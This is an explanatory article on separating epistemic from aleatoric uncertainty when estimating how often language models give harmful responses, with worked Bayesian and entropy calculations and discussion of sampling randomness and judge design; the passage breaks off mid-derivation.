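# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in estimates of language-model harm rates

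## What a harm rate is, and two reasons to be unsure about it

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and a chatbot that runs on one will now and then give a user something it should not, such as a recipe for a weapon or a script for a scam. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how often this happens. The quantity they try to measure is the harm rate: the probability that a response is harmful, averaged over a stated population of prompts at stated sampling settings. (A prompt is the text that a user sends. The sampling settings govern how much chance enters into the reply.)

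An evaluator can be unsure about harm for two reasons. She has seen a limited number of responses, so she does not know the harm rate exactly. Even if she did, she could not say whether the next response will be harmful, because the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Statisticians and engineers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge, and the second aleatoric, from the Latin for dice.

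### How evaluators measure it

Measuring a harm rate begins with a set of prompts. The evaluator may write them or take them from a public benchmark. In *The Instability of Safety*, for example, Larsen (2025) pooled 876 harmful requests from two well-known collections. The choice of prompts matters a good deal because a model's harm rate on blunt requests for bomb-making instructions will differ from its rate on a day's ordinary traffic.

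The model then answers each prompt, and this is where chance comes in. A model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the next step starts from the lengthened text. One unlucky draw near the beginning can turn a refusal into an answer. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest token. The model gives each token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before it converts them into probabilities:

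$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2. At temperature 1, the lower-scoring token comes up about 12% of the time, and at temperature 0.5, about 2%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

Next a judge, meaning the person or model that labels a response as harmful or not, goes through the responses. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat the judge as a function that returns 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text. On their definition a list of banned words would qualify, and so would a human moderator. Other judges grade more finely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used one that scores responses in quarter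 steps from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would have given a different rate. (Judges also make mistakes, which a later section takes up.)

The last step is an average. If $h_i$ is the label of response $i$, the estimate from $n$ responses is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i ,$$

that is, the number of harmful responses divided by the number of all responses.

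Some prompts draw harmful responses far more often than others. The per-prompt harm rate $p(x)$ is the probability that the model responds harmfully each time the evaluator sends prompt $x$. The harm rate $r$ is the average of $p(x)$ over the population of prompts. Angell and colleagues show why one response per prompt gives a poor estimate of $p(x)$. They sent 313 plainly harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When they generated a single greedy response to each query, 1.6% of the queries drew a harmful response. When they generated 10,000 responses to each query at temperature 1.0, 74.0% drew at least one. The 74.0% is not a harm rate, because it counts a query even if only one of its 10,000 responses was harmful. But it does mean that $p(x)$ was above zero for most of these queries, including many whose single response had looked safe.

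Published harm rates of a few percent are easy to find, but they mean rather little without details of the prompts, the settings and the judge. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which covers 42,000 pairs of prompt and response, reports a rate of 1.5% for a mid-sized Qwen model and an average of about 5.5% across the Gemma family. In its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported how often the model responded harmlessly to harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, 94.67% of responses were harmless, a harm rate of 5.33%. On the company's consumer site, which uses a system prompt, 99.53% were harmless, a harm rate of 0.47%. The harm rate therefore differed more than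 tenfold for the same underlying model. Anthropic also deliberately graded strictly, so some responses counted as harmful for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use.

### Two coins and a model

One coin has been tossed a million times and found to be fair. Another is slightly bent and has never been tossed, and nobody can tell which side the bend favours. A sensible person would say the probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both.

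Suppose we toss each coin ten times and each lands heads eight times. Our estimate of the chance of heads should stay at one half for the fair coin, because eight heads in ten is ordinary luck and we have a million earlier tosses. For the bent coin, if we began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, our estimate should rise to three quarters. This follows from Laplace's rule, which adds one to the heads and two to the tosses, giving 9/12. The uncertainty about the fair coin was all aleatoric, so the ten tosses could not reduce it. The uncertainty about the bent coin was partly epistemic, and the ten tosses removed some of that part. More tosses would remove nearly all of it, but the result of the next toss would still be uncertain because the aleatoric part would remain.

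There are purely epistemic cases too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A reader with no Swahili may put the odds at even, exactly as with a coin, but a dictionary settles the question for good. (It means head.)

A language model is like the bent coin. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 responses, each to a prompt drawn at random from her population, and finds one harmful response. The obvious guess is a rate of 1%, but she cannot rule out 0.3% or 4%. A model with a true rate of 1% produces exactly one harmful response in 100 about 37% of the time, compared with about 22% for a model with a rate of 0.3% and about 7% for one with a rate of 4%. Her uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, and labelling more responses will reduce it. Her uncertainty about whether the next response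 will be harmful is partly aleatoric, because some of it would remain even if she knew that the rate was exactly 1%.

Two evaluators can assign the same probability to harm in the next response while holding very different beliefs about the harm rate. For example, one might be certain that the rate is 1%, while the other is 99% confident that the model never responds harmfully to these prompts and thinks there is a 1% chance that it always does. Nobody would hold the second view, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Both evaluators put the chance of harm in the next response at 1%. Over the next hundred responses, the first expects a 63% chance of at least one harmful response, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The second expects only a 1% chance, but in that case all hundred would be harmful. The second evaluator would learn the rate from a single response, while the first would learn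 nothing about it, being already certain.

### Rates, estimates and the curve between them

The harm rate is a fixed number that the evaluator does not know. She estimates it from her labels, and the estimate would vary if she repeated the test. To express what she knows about the rate, she needs a probability distribution over its possible values, which is a curve that is higher where the rate is more plausible. Her prior is this curve before she sees any labels, and her posterior is the curve after she has taken them into account. She uses Bayes' theorem to get the posterior, multiplying the prior's height at each possible rate by the probability of the observed labels at that rate, then rescaling the curve so that the area under it is 1.

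An interval summarises the curve by a range. Suppose her prior is flat, so that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If she then finds one harmful response in 100, her posterior has 95% of its probability between about 0.24% and 5.4%. Its average is close to 2%, rather than the observed 1%, because with so little data the prior still affects the result. The flat prior makes a harm rate of 50% as plausible as one of 1%, which few people who have used a recent chatbot would accept. Had she found 10 harmful responses in 1,000, the interval would run from about 0.55% to 1.8% and the choice of prior would matter much less.

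Evaluators who would rather not choose a prior can use a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the test many times, intervals computed this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues start from the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard choice for counts of yes-or-no outcomes. For one harmful response in 100, it runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The two intervals mean slightly different things, but with either one, an evaluator with 100 labels cannot confidently distinguish a model that is harmful once in a thousand responses from one that is harmful once in twenty.

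The idea of drawing a probability curve over an unknown frequency goes back to the eighteenth century, to Thomas Bayes and to Laplace, whose rule for the bent coin gives the average of such a curve. Risk analysts later applied it to engineering, and to nuclear power in particular. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, noted that people had argued over the meaning of probability for two centuries and suggested that both camps were right about different things. They kept the word "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, even trials that take place only in thought, and "probability" for a numerical measure of someone's state of knowledge. Ask how often a coin will land heads in 10,000 tosses, and the honest answer is a curve $p(\phi)$ over the possible frequencies $\phi$. Kaplan and Garrick called this format "probability of frequency". The probability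 of heads on the next toss follows from it as an average:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \int_0^1 \phi \, p(\phi) \, d\phi$$

The average is not enough to recover the curve, because many curves have the same average. Of the two evaluators who agreed on 1%, one had a curve with a single spike at 1%, and the other had a curve with a tall spike at zero and a tiny one at 100%.

Kaplan and Garrick's worked example was how often a turbine trips, or shuts itself down, at one power plant. They built the prior from what an analyst knows about the turbine's design and about similar plants, and used the plant's own record so far as the evidence. The procedure carries over fairly easily to harm rates, with earlier models in place of similar plants and the new labels in place of the plant's record, but often no one knows how similar a new model is to its predecessors.

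Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, described the curve as fat at first and narrower with each item of evidence, until it becomes a spike. He also listed "aleatory" as a synonym for frequency and "epistemic" as a synonym for probability in the sense of confidence. For a harm rate, then, the width of the curve is the epistemic uncertainty, and the aleatoric uncertainty is what remains once the curve has narrowed to a spike.

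### What "irreducible" means

Hüllermeier and Waegeman define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of uncertainty and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, but they acknowledge that this definition looks blurry on closer inspection. An analyst can reduce uncertainty by collecting more data within a fixed problem setting, but she can also change the setting. If two groups overlap when she describes each case by one measurement, adding a second may separate them cleanly and remove uncertainty that had looked irreducible.

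For a harm rate, "irreducible" should be read as irreducible by testing. No number of further labels will make a model's next response less random. Changing the model or its settings might. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt and saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Greedy decoding ought to remove the randomness altogether, but in practice it does not quite. When Larsen repeated each prompt five times at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Larsen attributes this to small differences in floating-point arithmetic on the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge. At temperature 1.0 the figure was between roughly 12% and 24%. (Whether variability of this sort deserves the name aleatoric at all is a matter of dispute, and has a section of its own.)

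Less variability does not necessarily mean less harm. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance with harmful requests, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, where the labels were least stable, possibly because the output at that setting is less coherent and so less useful. Changing the settings also changes which harm rate is being estimated. The old labels are only indirect evidence about the new rate, so an evaluator who removes some aleatoric uncertainty this way may end up with more epistemic uncertainty.

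### The evaluator's uncertainty and the model's

Most research on uncertainty in language models applies the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" to a different problem, which is how unsure the model is about the right answer to a question. Researchers want to measure this mainly to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested the usual methods, many of which look at how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. If a user asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, the only right answer is insulin, so a wide spread is a sign of ignorance. If the user asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, several answers are right, and a wide spread may be what a well-informed model should produce. On trivia questions with one right answer, the methods scored between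 0.65 and 0.91 at ranking questions by the model's ignorance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On questions with several valid answers, they scored close to chance. An evaluator measuring a harm rate doesn't depend on these methods. She is unsure how often the model responds harmfully, and she can reduce that uncertainty by labelling more responses, regardless of how confident the model's own probabilities are.

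## Splitting the uncertainty about a single harm rate

In the simplest case, the only unknown parameter is the harm rate, $\theta$. An evaluator draws a new prompt from her population for each response, the model answers it once, and a judge who makes no mistakes labels the answer. Let $Y$ be the next label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Given $\theta$, the labels are independent and each has probability $\theta$ of being 1. As long as every prompt is new, differences between prompts are just part of the randomness in each label. The mean of her posterior over $\theta$, $m$, is also her probability that the next response will be harmful.

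### The variance of the next label

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the evaluator knew $\theta$, the variance of the next label would be $\theta(1-\theta)$. This variance is 0.0099 when the rate is 1%, and it peaks at 0.25 when the rate is 50%, where the label is hardest to guess.

Since she does not know $\theta$, her best guess at the label is $m$, and she can miss for two reasons:

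$$Y - m = (Y - \theta) + (\theta - m)$$

The first bracket is the luck of the draw, and the second is her error about the rate. Square both sides and average. The cross term drops out, because $Y - \theta$ averages zero whatever the value of $\theta$, and this leaves the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

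Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) proposed these two terms as measures of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for classifiers in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. Their interpretation also applies to an evaluator who predicts the next label with a number and wants to minimize her expected squared error. Her best prediction is $m$, which has an expected squared error of $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. If she first learned the true rate, she would predict $\theta$ instead, and her expected squared error would be $E[\theta(1-\theta)]$. The epistemic term is the reduction in expected squared error from learning the rate.

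The total has a simpler form. A label is either 0 or 1, so $Y^2 = Y$, and therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[Y^2] - E[Y]^2 = m - m^2 = m(1-m).$$

The total depends only on the mean of an evaluator's belief, so it doesn't determine the split. The two evaluators from the previous section, one certain of a 1% rate and the other allowing only 0% or 100%, both have a total of 0.0099. All of it is aleatoric for the evaluator who is certain, and all of it is epistemic for the other, because $\theta(1-\theta)$ is zero at both rates she considers possible.

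The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters for a forecast about many responses, even if the evaluator cannot wait or gather more evidence, as the arithmetic below shows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant for an agent who is forced to make a prediction, which is correct when the prediction is about a single response.

Both terms describe the evaluator's belief, which may be wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the same two terms from the squared error, along with a third, the squared distance between $m$ and the true rate. An evaluator who is certain of 1% when the true rate is 4% has no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, but her estimate is off by three percentage points. She cannot calculate the third term without the true rate. How far a small epistemic term should reassure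 her therefore depends on the prompts and the prior behind it.

### Updating a belief by counting

To put numbers on the two terms, the evaluator needs a curve. The usual choice for an unknown rate is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, and whose height at $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ the curve is flat. Its attraction is what happens when labels arrive. If she finds $h$ harmful responses among $n$, the probability of those labels at a given rate is proportional to $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{n-h}$. Bayes' theorem tells her to multiply the prior by this, and multiplying powers of the same quantity just adds the exponents:

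$$\text{Beta}(a, b) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a+h,\; b+n-h)$$

So she adds the number of harmful responses to $a$ and the number of harmless ones to $b$. The mean is then $a/(a+b)$, which for a flat prior is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, Laplace's rule again. The sum $s = a + b$ measures all the evidence in the belief, with the prior counted as a few extra labels.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend the same kind of counting for scoring language models on competition mathematics. For right-or-wrong answers, they start with a flat prior for each problem, count the successes and failures, and calculate the mean and standard deviation from formulas, without simulation. They give each problem its own rate, rather than the single rate used here. Their method can also include results from an earlier version of a model as extra counts in the prior. This needs some care for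 harm rates, because giving old labels the same weight as new ones assumes that the rate has not changed, and developers often retrain a model specifically to change it.

The variance of a beta distribution is $m(1-m)/(s+1)$. Dividing by the total, $m(1-m)$, gives the epistemic share of the uncertainty about the next label:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = \frac{1}{s+1}$$

The mean cancels, so for an evaluator who starts from a flat prior, the epistemic share of her uncertainty about the next response depends only on the number of labels she has seen. The share is 1/3 before she sees any labels, 1/13 after 10 and 1/103 after 100. After 100 labels, about 99% of her uncertainty is therefore aleatoric.

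The starting figure of one third looks odd because a flat prior is supposed to represent complete ignorance of the rate, and one might expect ignorance to be entirely epistemic. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to a related measure based on entropy, which also counts most of the uncertainty in a flat prior (72%) as aleatoric. They argue that an ideal measure would make total and epistemic uncertainty both as large as possible at the outset. If the two had the same maximum, nothing would be left for the aleatoric part, so the parts could not add up to the total whenever the process had any real randomness.

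The aleatoric term falls because it is the evaluator's current guess at how random the labels are, averaged over every rate she considers possible. Under a flat prior, a rate of 50% is as likely as 1%, and the guess starts at 1/6, or about 0.167. After one harmful response in 100, it falls to about 0.019, although the model's randomness has not changed. When Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on increasing amounts of data, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also started high and then fell in three of four cases.

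Their criticism is a good reason not to read the aleatoric term as a measurement of the model when labels are few. As they say, it does not affect the arithmetic, and the two terms still add up as expected penalties. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) defends the addition on these grounds, because epistemic uncertainty is by definition the extra loss from not knowing the true rate. The disagreement has little practical effect for an evaluator with several hundred labels, because her estimate of the randomness is by then close to the truth in absolute terms.

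### Two evaluators who agree on 1%

Two evaluators test the same model, each starting with a flat prior on its harm rate. One labels 98 responses and finds none harmful, while the other labels 998 and finds 9 harmful. Their posteriors are Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990), which both have a mean of exactly 1%.

Both evaluators give the next response a 1% chance of being harmful, with a variance of 0.0099, but they differ greatly in how uncertain they are about the rate itself. The standard deviation of the rate (the square root of its variance) is about 0.99 percentage points for the evaluator with 98 labels, which is about as large as the estimate, and 0.31 for the evaluator with 998. The 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 3.7% for the smaller test and from about 0.5% to 1.7% for the larger one. The evaluator with 98 labels should give a 13.5% probability that the true rate exceeds 2%, and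 the other should give about 0.5%.

None of this is visible in the variance of the next label, where the epistemic share is 1/101 for one evaluator and 1/1001 for the other. Chance accounts for at least 99% of the uncertainty in both cases, but that doesn't mean both evaluators have tested enough, unless the model will answer only one more prompt.

### From one response to a million

Let $H$ be the number of harmful responses among the next $M$, with prompts from the same population and the same settings. If the evaluator knew $\theta$, she would expect $M\theta$ of them, with variance $M\theta(1-\theta)$, because the variances of independent labels add. Applying the law of total variance to the count gives

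$$\mathrm{Var}(H) = \underbrace{M \, E[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{M^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term grows in proportion to $M$ and the epistemic term in proportion to $M^2$. Much of the random variation between responses tends to cancel when they are added up, but an error in the estimated rate doesn't cancel because it pushes every response in the same direction.

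Uncertainty about the total number of harmful responses depends heavily on whether all the responses share the same unknown harm rate. Suppose one model has a harm rate of 0.5% and another 1.5%, and a company is equally likely to deploy either one for a million responses. The expected number of harmful responses is 10,000, and uncertainty about which model will be used alone contributes a standard deviation of 5,000. If the company instead picks a model at random for each response, the expected number is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is only about 100. In both cases, any single response has a 1% chance of being harmful. Alamri and colleagues make a parallel point about ensembles, which are groups of models that give a joint prediction. Disagreement between the models counts as epistemic when only one will be deployed and the choice is not settled, but as part of the ordinary randomness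 when all of them are in use.

For a beta belief the comparison between the terms is very simple. The aleatoric one is $M\,m(1-m)\,s/(s+1)$ and the epistemic one is $M^2\,m(1-m)/(s+1)$, so they stand in the ratio $s$ to $M$. The epistemic share of the uncertainty about the count is therefore

$$\frac{M}{M+s}.$$

The terms are equal when $M = s$, that is, when the deployment is as large as the test (plus the little that the prior contributes). Beyond that point the epistemic term dominates. Here is the share for the two evaluators:

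| Future responses | After 98 labels | After 998 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Both evaluators expect 10 of the next 1,000 responses to be harmful. The standard deviation of that forecast should be about 10.4 for the evaluator with 98 labels and about 4.4 for the one with 998. Chance alone would give each forecast a standard deviation of about 3.1, so nearly all of the difference comes from how uncertain each evaluator is about the harm rate.

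The forecasts differ in shape as well as width, as they did for the pair in the previous section. The evaluator with 98 labels gives a 50% chance of at least one harmful response in the next 100, while the evaluator with 998 labels gives 62%. The first figure is lower because the evaluator with fewer labels puts more probability on harm rates close to zero.

A realistic deployment is far larger than any test. Suppose an evaluator finds 3 harmful responses in 1,000, and she started from Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default that counts as half a harmful response and half a harmless one. (With so few harmful responses the choice of prior still matters, and a flat one would have raised the estimate by about a seventh.) Her posterior is Beta(3.5, 997.5), with $s = 1{,}001$ and a mean of 0.35%. She wants a forecast for the next million responses:

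$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{expected harmful responses} &= 1{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3.5}{1{,}001} \approx 3{,}500\\
\text{aleatoric standard deviation} &= \sqrt{M\,E[\theta(1-\theta)]} \approx 59\\
\text{epistemic standard deviation} &= M\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)} \approx 1{,}865
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the variances, rather than the standard deviations, gives a combined standard deviation of about 1,866. The randomness of a million separate replies adds only 1 to this figure, so nearly all her uncertainty about the number of harmful responses comes from her uncertainty about the rate.

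Her 95% interval for the count runs from about 850 to 8,000, extending much further above the estimate than below it. Going two standard deviations either side of the mean would put the lower end at about minus 230 harmful responses. Hariri and colleagues warn that methods relying on a bell-shaped curve can give impossible intervals like this when samples are small, and can also give intervals of zero width. Her thousand labels are a small sample in this sense because they include only three harmful responses.

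More labelling reduces the epistemic uncertainty, but slowly. If she labelled 10,000 in total and found 30 harmful, the epistemic standard deviation would fall to about 550, while the aleatoric one would stay in the fifties. She would need about a million labels, equal to the size of the deployment, to make the two equal.

All of this assumes that the million prompts resemble the thousand. If users send quite different prompts, the forecast is for the wrong $\theta$, and neither uncertainty term reflects this error.

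### The same split in bits

Much of the machine-learning literature measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ is

$$H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has none. The split takes the same form as before:

$$\underbrace{H_2(m)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[H_2(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

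The aleatoric term is the entropy that the evaluator expects to remain once she knows the rate. The epistemic term, $I(Y;\theta)$, is the mutual information between the label and the rate, which is how much she expects to learn about either one from observing the other. Sale and colleagues show in their later paper that the variance and entropy versions come from the same construction with different loss functions. Squared error gives variance, and log-loss gives entropy. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily.

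For a beta belief the expected entropy has an exact formula,

$$E[H_2(\theta)] = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\psi(s+1) - \frac{a}{s}\,\psi(a+1) - \frac{b}{s}\,\psi(b+1)\right],$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which most statistical software includes and which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The two evaluators who agree on 1% come out as follows:

| Measure and belief | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
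|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, Beta(1, 99) | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.000098 | 1.0% |
| Variance, Beta(10, 990) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0000099 | 0.1% |
| Entropy in bits, Beta(1, 99) | 0.0808 | 0.0747 | 0.0061 | 7.5% |
| Entropy in bits, Beta(10, 990) | 0.0808 | 0.0801 | 0.0007 | 0.9% |

Again the totals are identical and the evaluator with fewer labels has the larger epistemic term. The entropy version gives that term a share seven to nine times larger, however, and the reason is how low the rate is. Alamri and colleagues trace disagreements of this kind to the curvature of the penalty. For the squared error the curvature is the same at every rate, but for the log-loss it rises steeply as a probability approaches zero. When a belief is narrow, this gives an approximation:

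$$I(Y;\theta) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{2\ln 2 \; m(1-m)}$$

An uncertainty of a given width in percentage points counts for about 25 times as much at a rate of 1% as at 50%. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that the two measures roughly match when outcomes are close to bell-shaped and equally variable whatever the unknown quantity turns out to be. Harm labels at low rates meet neither requirement. Their variance is nearly ten times as large at a rate of 3% as at 0.3%.

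Variance and mutual information always rank two beta beliefs in the same order if their means are equal, but can rank them in opposite orders if their means differ. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training, and finds 499 harmful responses in 998. From a flat prior, her belief is Beta(500, 500), with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The standard deviation after the 98 harmless responses above was 0.99 points. She is therefore more uncertain about the jailbreak rate by variance, but less uncertain by mutual information, with 0.0007 bits against 0.0061. This happens because the mean cancels when we substitute the variance of a beta distribution into the approximation for mutual information, leaving about $0.72/(s+1)$ bits. Mutual information therefore follows the amount of evidence fairly closely, while the variance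 of the rate depends on how wide the curve is in percentage points.

Whether this counts against entropy is a matter of opinion. Wimmer and colleagues think that shifting a belief to higher or lower rates without changing its width should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, which is true of variance but not of mutual information. Their example compares a belief spread evenly over rates from 30% to 70% with one spread evenly from 45% to 85%, and they report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is real but much smaller than they report. The effect is large near zero, where it seems rather sensible, because few evaluators would treat an elevenfold increase from 0.1% to 1.1% as equivalent to an increase from 50% to 51%.

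Variance is the natural measure for an evaluator who wants to estimate the number of harmful responses in a deployment, because it directly gives the formula for $M$ responses. If she cares about ratios, such as whether one model is ten times safer than another, mutual information is closer to what she wants. She can compute both in a spreadsheet, but researchers who study a model's uncertainty about its own answers have less choice, because their $\theta$ stands for all of the model's internal parameters. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) use the variance version for the epistemic part because they know of no workable way to estimate mutual information at that scale.

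## Whether variability in responses is really irreducible

The arithmetic so far assumes that the analyst has already decided which unknowns belong to the harm rate and which count as chance. Critics of the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty point out that the analyst could have decided differently. If they are right, nobody can tell whether the variability in a model's responses is irreducible until the analyst specifies what she is trying to estimate.

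### The argument against a fixed line

The best-known version comes from engineering. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define both terms by reference to the person doing the analysis. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if she does not. The case against a fixed line then goes roughly like this:

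1. Uncertainty about an outcome is aleatoric only if learning more would not reduce it.
2. How much anyone can learn depends on which variables the analysis includes and which data the analyst can collect.
3. The analyst chooses the variables and, within limits, the data.
4. So whether an uncertainty is aleatoric depends on her choices.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) supports this step with the example of a die roll, which is predictable given enough microscopic detail and random only for a model that leaves that detail out. It also says this reasoning has limits in fundamental physics, where the theory itself may contain chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, who defend the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, also accept step 2, quoting Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the terms have a clear meaning only "within the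 confines of a model of analysis".

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen also draw the stronger conclusion that labelling uncertainty aleatoric or epistemic is a subjective choice, which tells other people what the modeller intends to reduce, according to *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Kirchhof and colleagues adapt the argument to a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. While the chatbot is still asking, its uncertainty about the right answer is epistemic. Once it stops, the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, but it becomes epistemic again if the chatbot has another question to ask.

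The stronger conclusion does not follow from the four steps, because choosing which variables to include is different from intending to learn more about them. Suppose the evaluator with 98 harmless labels from the previous section runs out of budget. She no longer intends to reduce her uncertainty about the rate, but her forecast for a million responses still has a standard deviation of about 9,900 harmful responses, because all million share one unknown rate. If chance were the only source of uncertainty, the standard deviation would be about 100.

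Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider the epistemic and aleatoric labels useful in practice. An expert report on earthquake-hazard methods also defended the distinction, as an aid to communication, discipline and completeness. In a review published by the National Academies Press, the report's reviewers did not consider this a clear rationale. They thought it undesirable that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depended on which models the analysts had selected, and they questioned whether users needed the distinction to make decisions.

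### A response whose seed is known

The software that draws a model's tokens usually relies on a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. With the same prompt, seed, settings and arithmetic, the model produces the same response every time. An evaluator who has a copy of the model and knows the seed of the next response can therefore find out whether it will be harmful by generating it in advance. (The seed is of little use without the model, because there is no known shortcut from the seed to the label.)

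Let $f(x,s)$ be the label that prompt $x$ draws with seed $s$. The per-prompt harm rate is an average over seeds:

$$p(x) = E_s[f(x,s)]$$

The variance of the label is $p(x)(1-p(x))$ if she doesn't know the seed and zero if she does. If she sends one prompt 100 times with the same seed, she gets 100 copies of a single label and learns no more about $p(x)$ than from one.

Uncertainty due to the random seed can be epistemic or aleatoric, depending on the quantity being estimated. If that quantity is the label of one particular response, generated with a specific seed, the uncertainty is epistemic, much like not knowing what a Swahili word means. But a harm rate averages over whatever seeds users happen to get, so for that estimate the variation from seed to seed is aleatoric.

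### Temperature zero

Larsen's repeated tests at temperature 0 show that greedy decoding is not always deterministic, so an evaluator who sets the aleatoric term to zero and relies on one response per prompt will sometimes be wrong. Larsen found variability in 5% to 12% of prompts, but the true share is probably higher because five attempts often miss it. A prompt that draws a harmful response one time in twenty would show mixed labels in only about 23% of five-attempt tests.

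Rounding, along with an inconsistent judge, explains part of the variability. A computer rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a token's score very slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, that may be enough to change which one the software picks, and the text can diverge from there. An engineer with full control of the hardware could record the order of the additions or keep it constant. An outside evaluator who reaches the model over the internet can do neither, so she has to treat this variation as noise even though the engineer could trace its cause.

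If the evaluator wants to estimate the harm rate of the service as users experience it, the rounding is part of the service. The variation it causes is then aleatoric, and she should sample it by repeating prompts. If she instead wants to know the one response that exact arithmetic would give, her uncertainty is epistemic, because that response is fixed.

### A harm that depends on unrecorded wording

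Suppose an evaluator records only the topic of each request, and finds that 10% of requests about picking locks draw a harmful response. Within the topic, harm appears to strike at random. She then goes back to the prompts and notices that a tenth of them ask for a scene in a novel. Those draw harmful responses 91% of the time and the rest do so 1% of the time, which gives the same 10% overall. With her original records, the variance of a label was $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Once she knows the wording, the average variance that remains is

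$$0.1 \times (0.91 \times 0.09) + 0.9 \times (0.01 \times 0.99) \approx 0.017.$$

About four fifths of the apparent randomness came from differences between prompts, and recording one more feature removed that part, as with the overlapping groups in the first section.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a richer description tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because the analyst has more to estimate from the same data. If our evaluator has 100 labels, 10 of them harmful, and starts from a flat prior, the standard deviation of her pooled rate is about 3 percentage points. When she splits the labels by wording, only 10 concern scenes in novels. If 9 of those were harmful, the standard deviation for that rate is about 10 percentage points.

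When the target quantity is the harm rate over all requests about locks, in the proportions that users send them, wording is part of the luck of which request comes next. It stops being luck when the target is the rate for one wording, or for one exact prompt. (Some researchers call the variance between questions irreducible, a usage that the next section examines.)

### An average over repeated responses

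Now suppose she sends a single prompt $k$ times, with a new seed each time, and averages the labels. If the per-prompt harm rate is $p$, then

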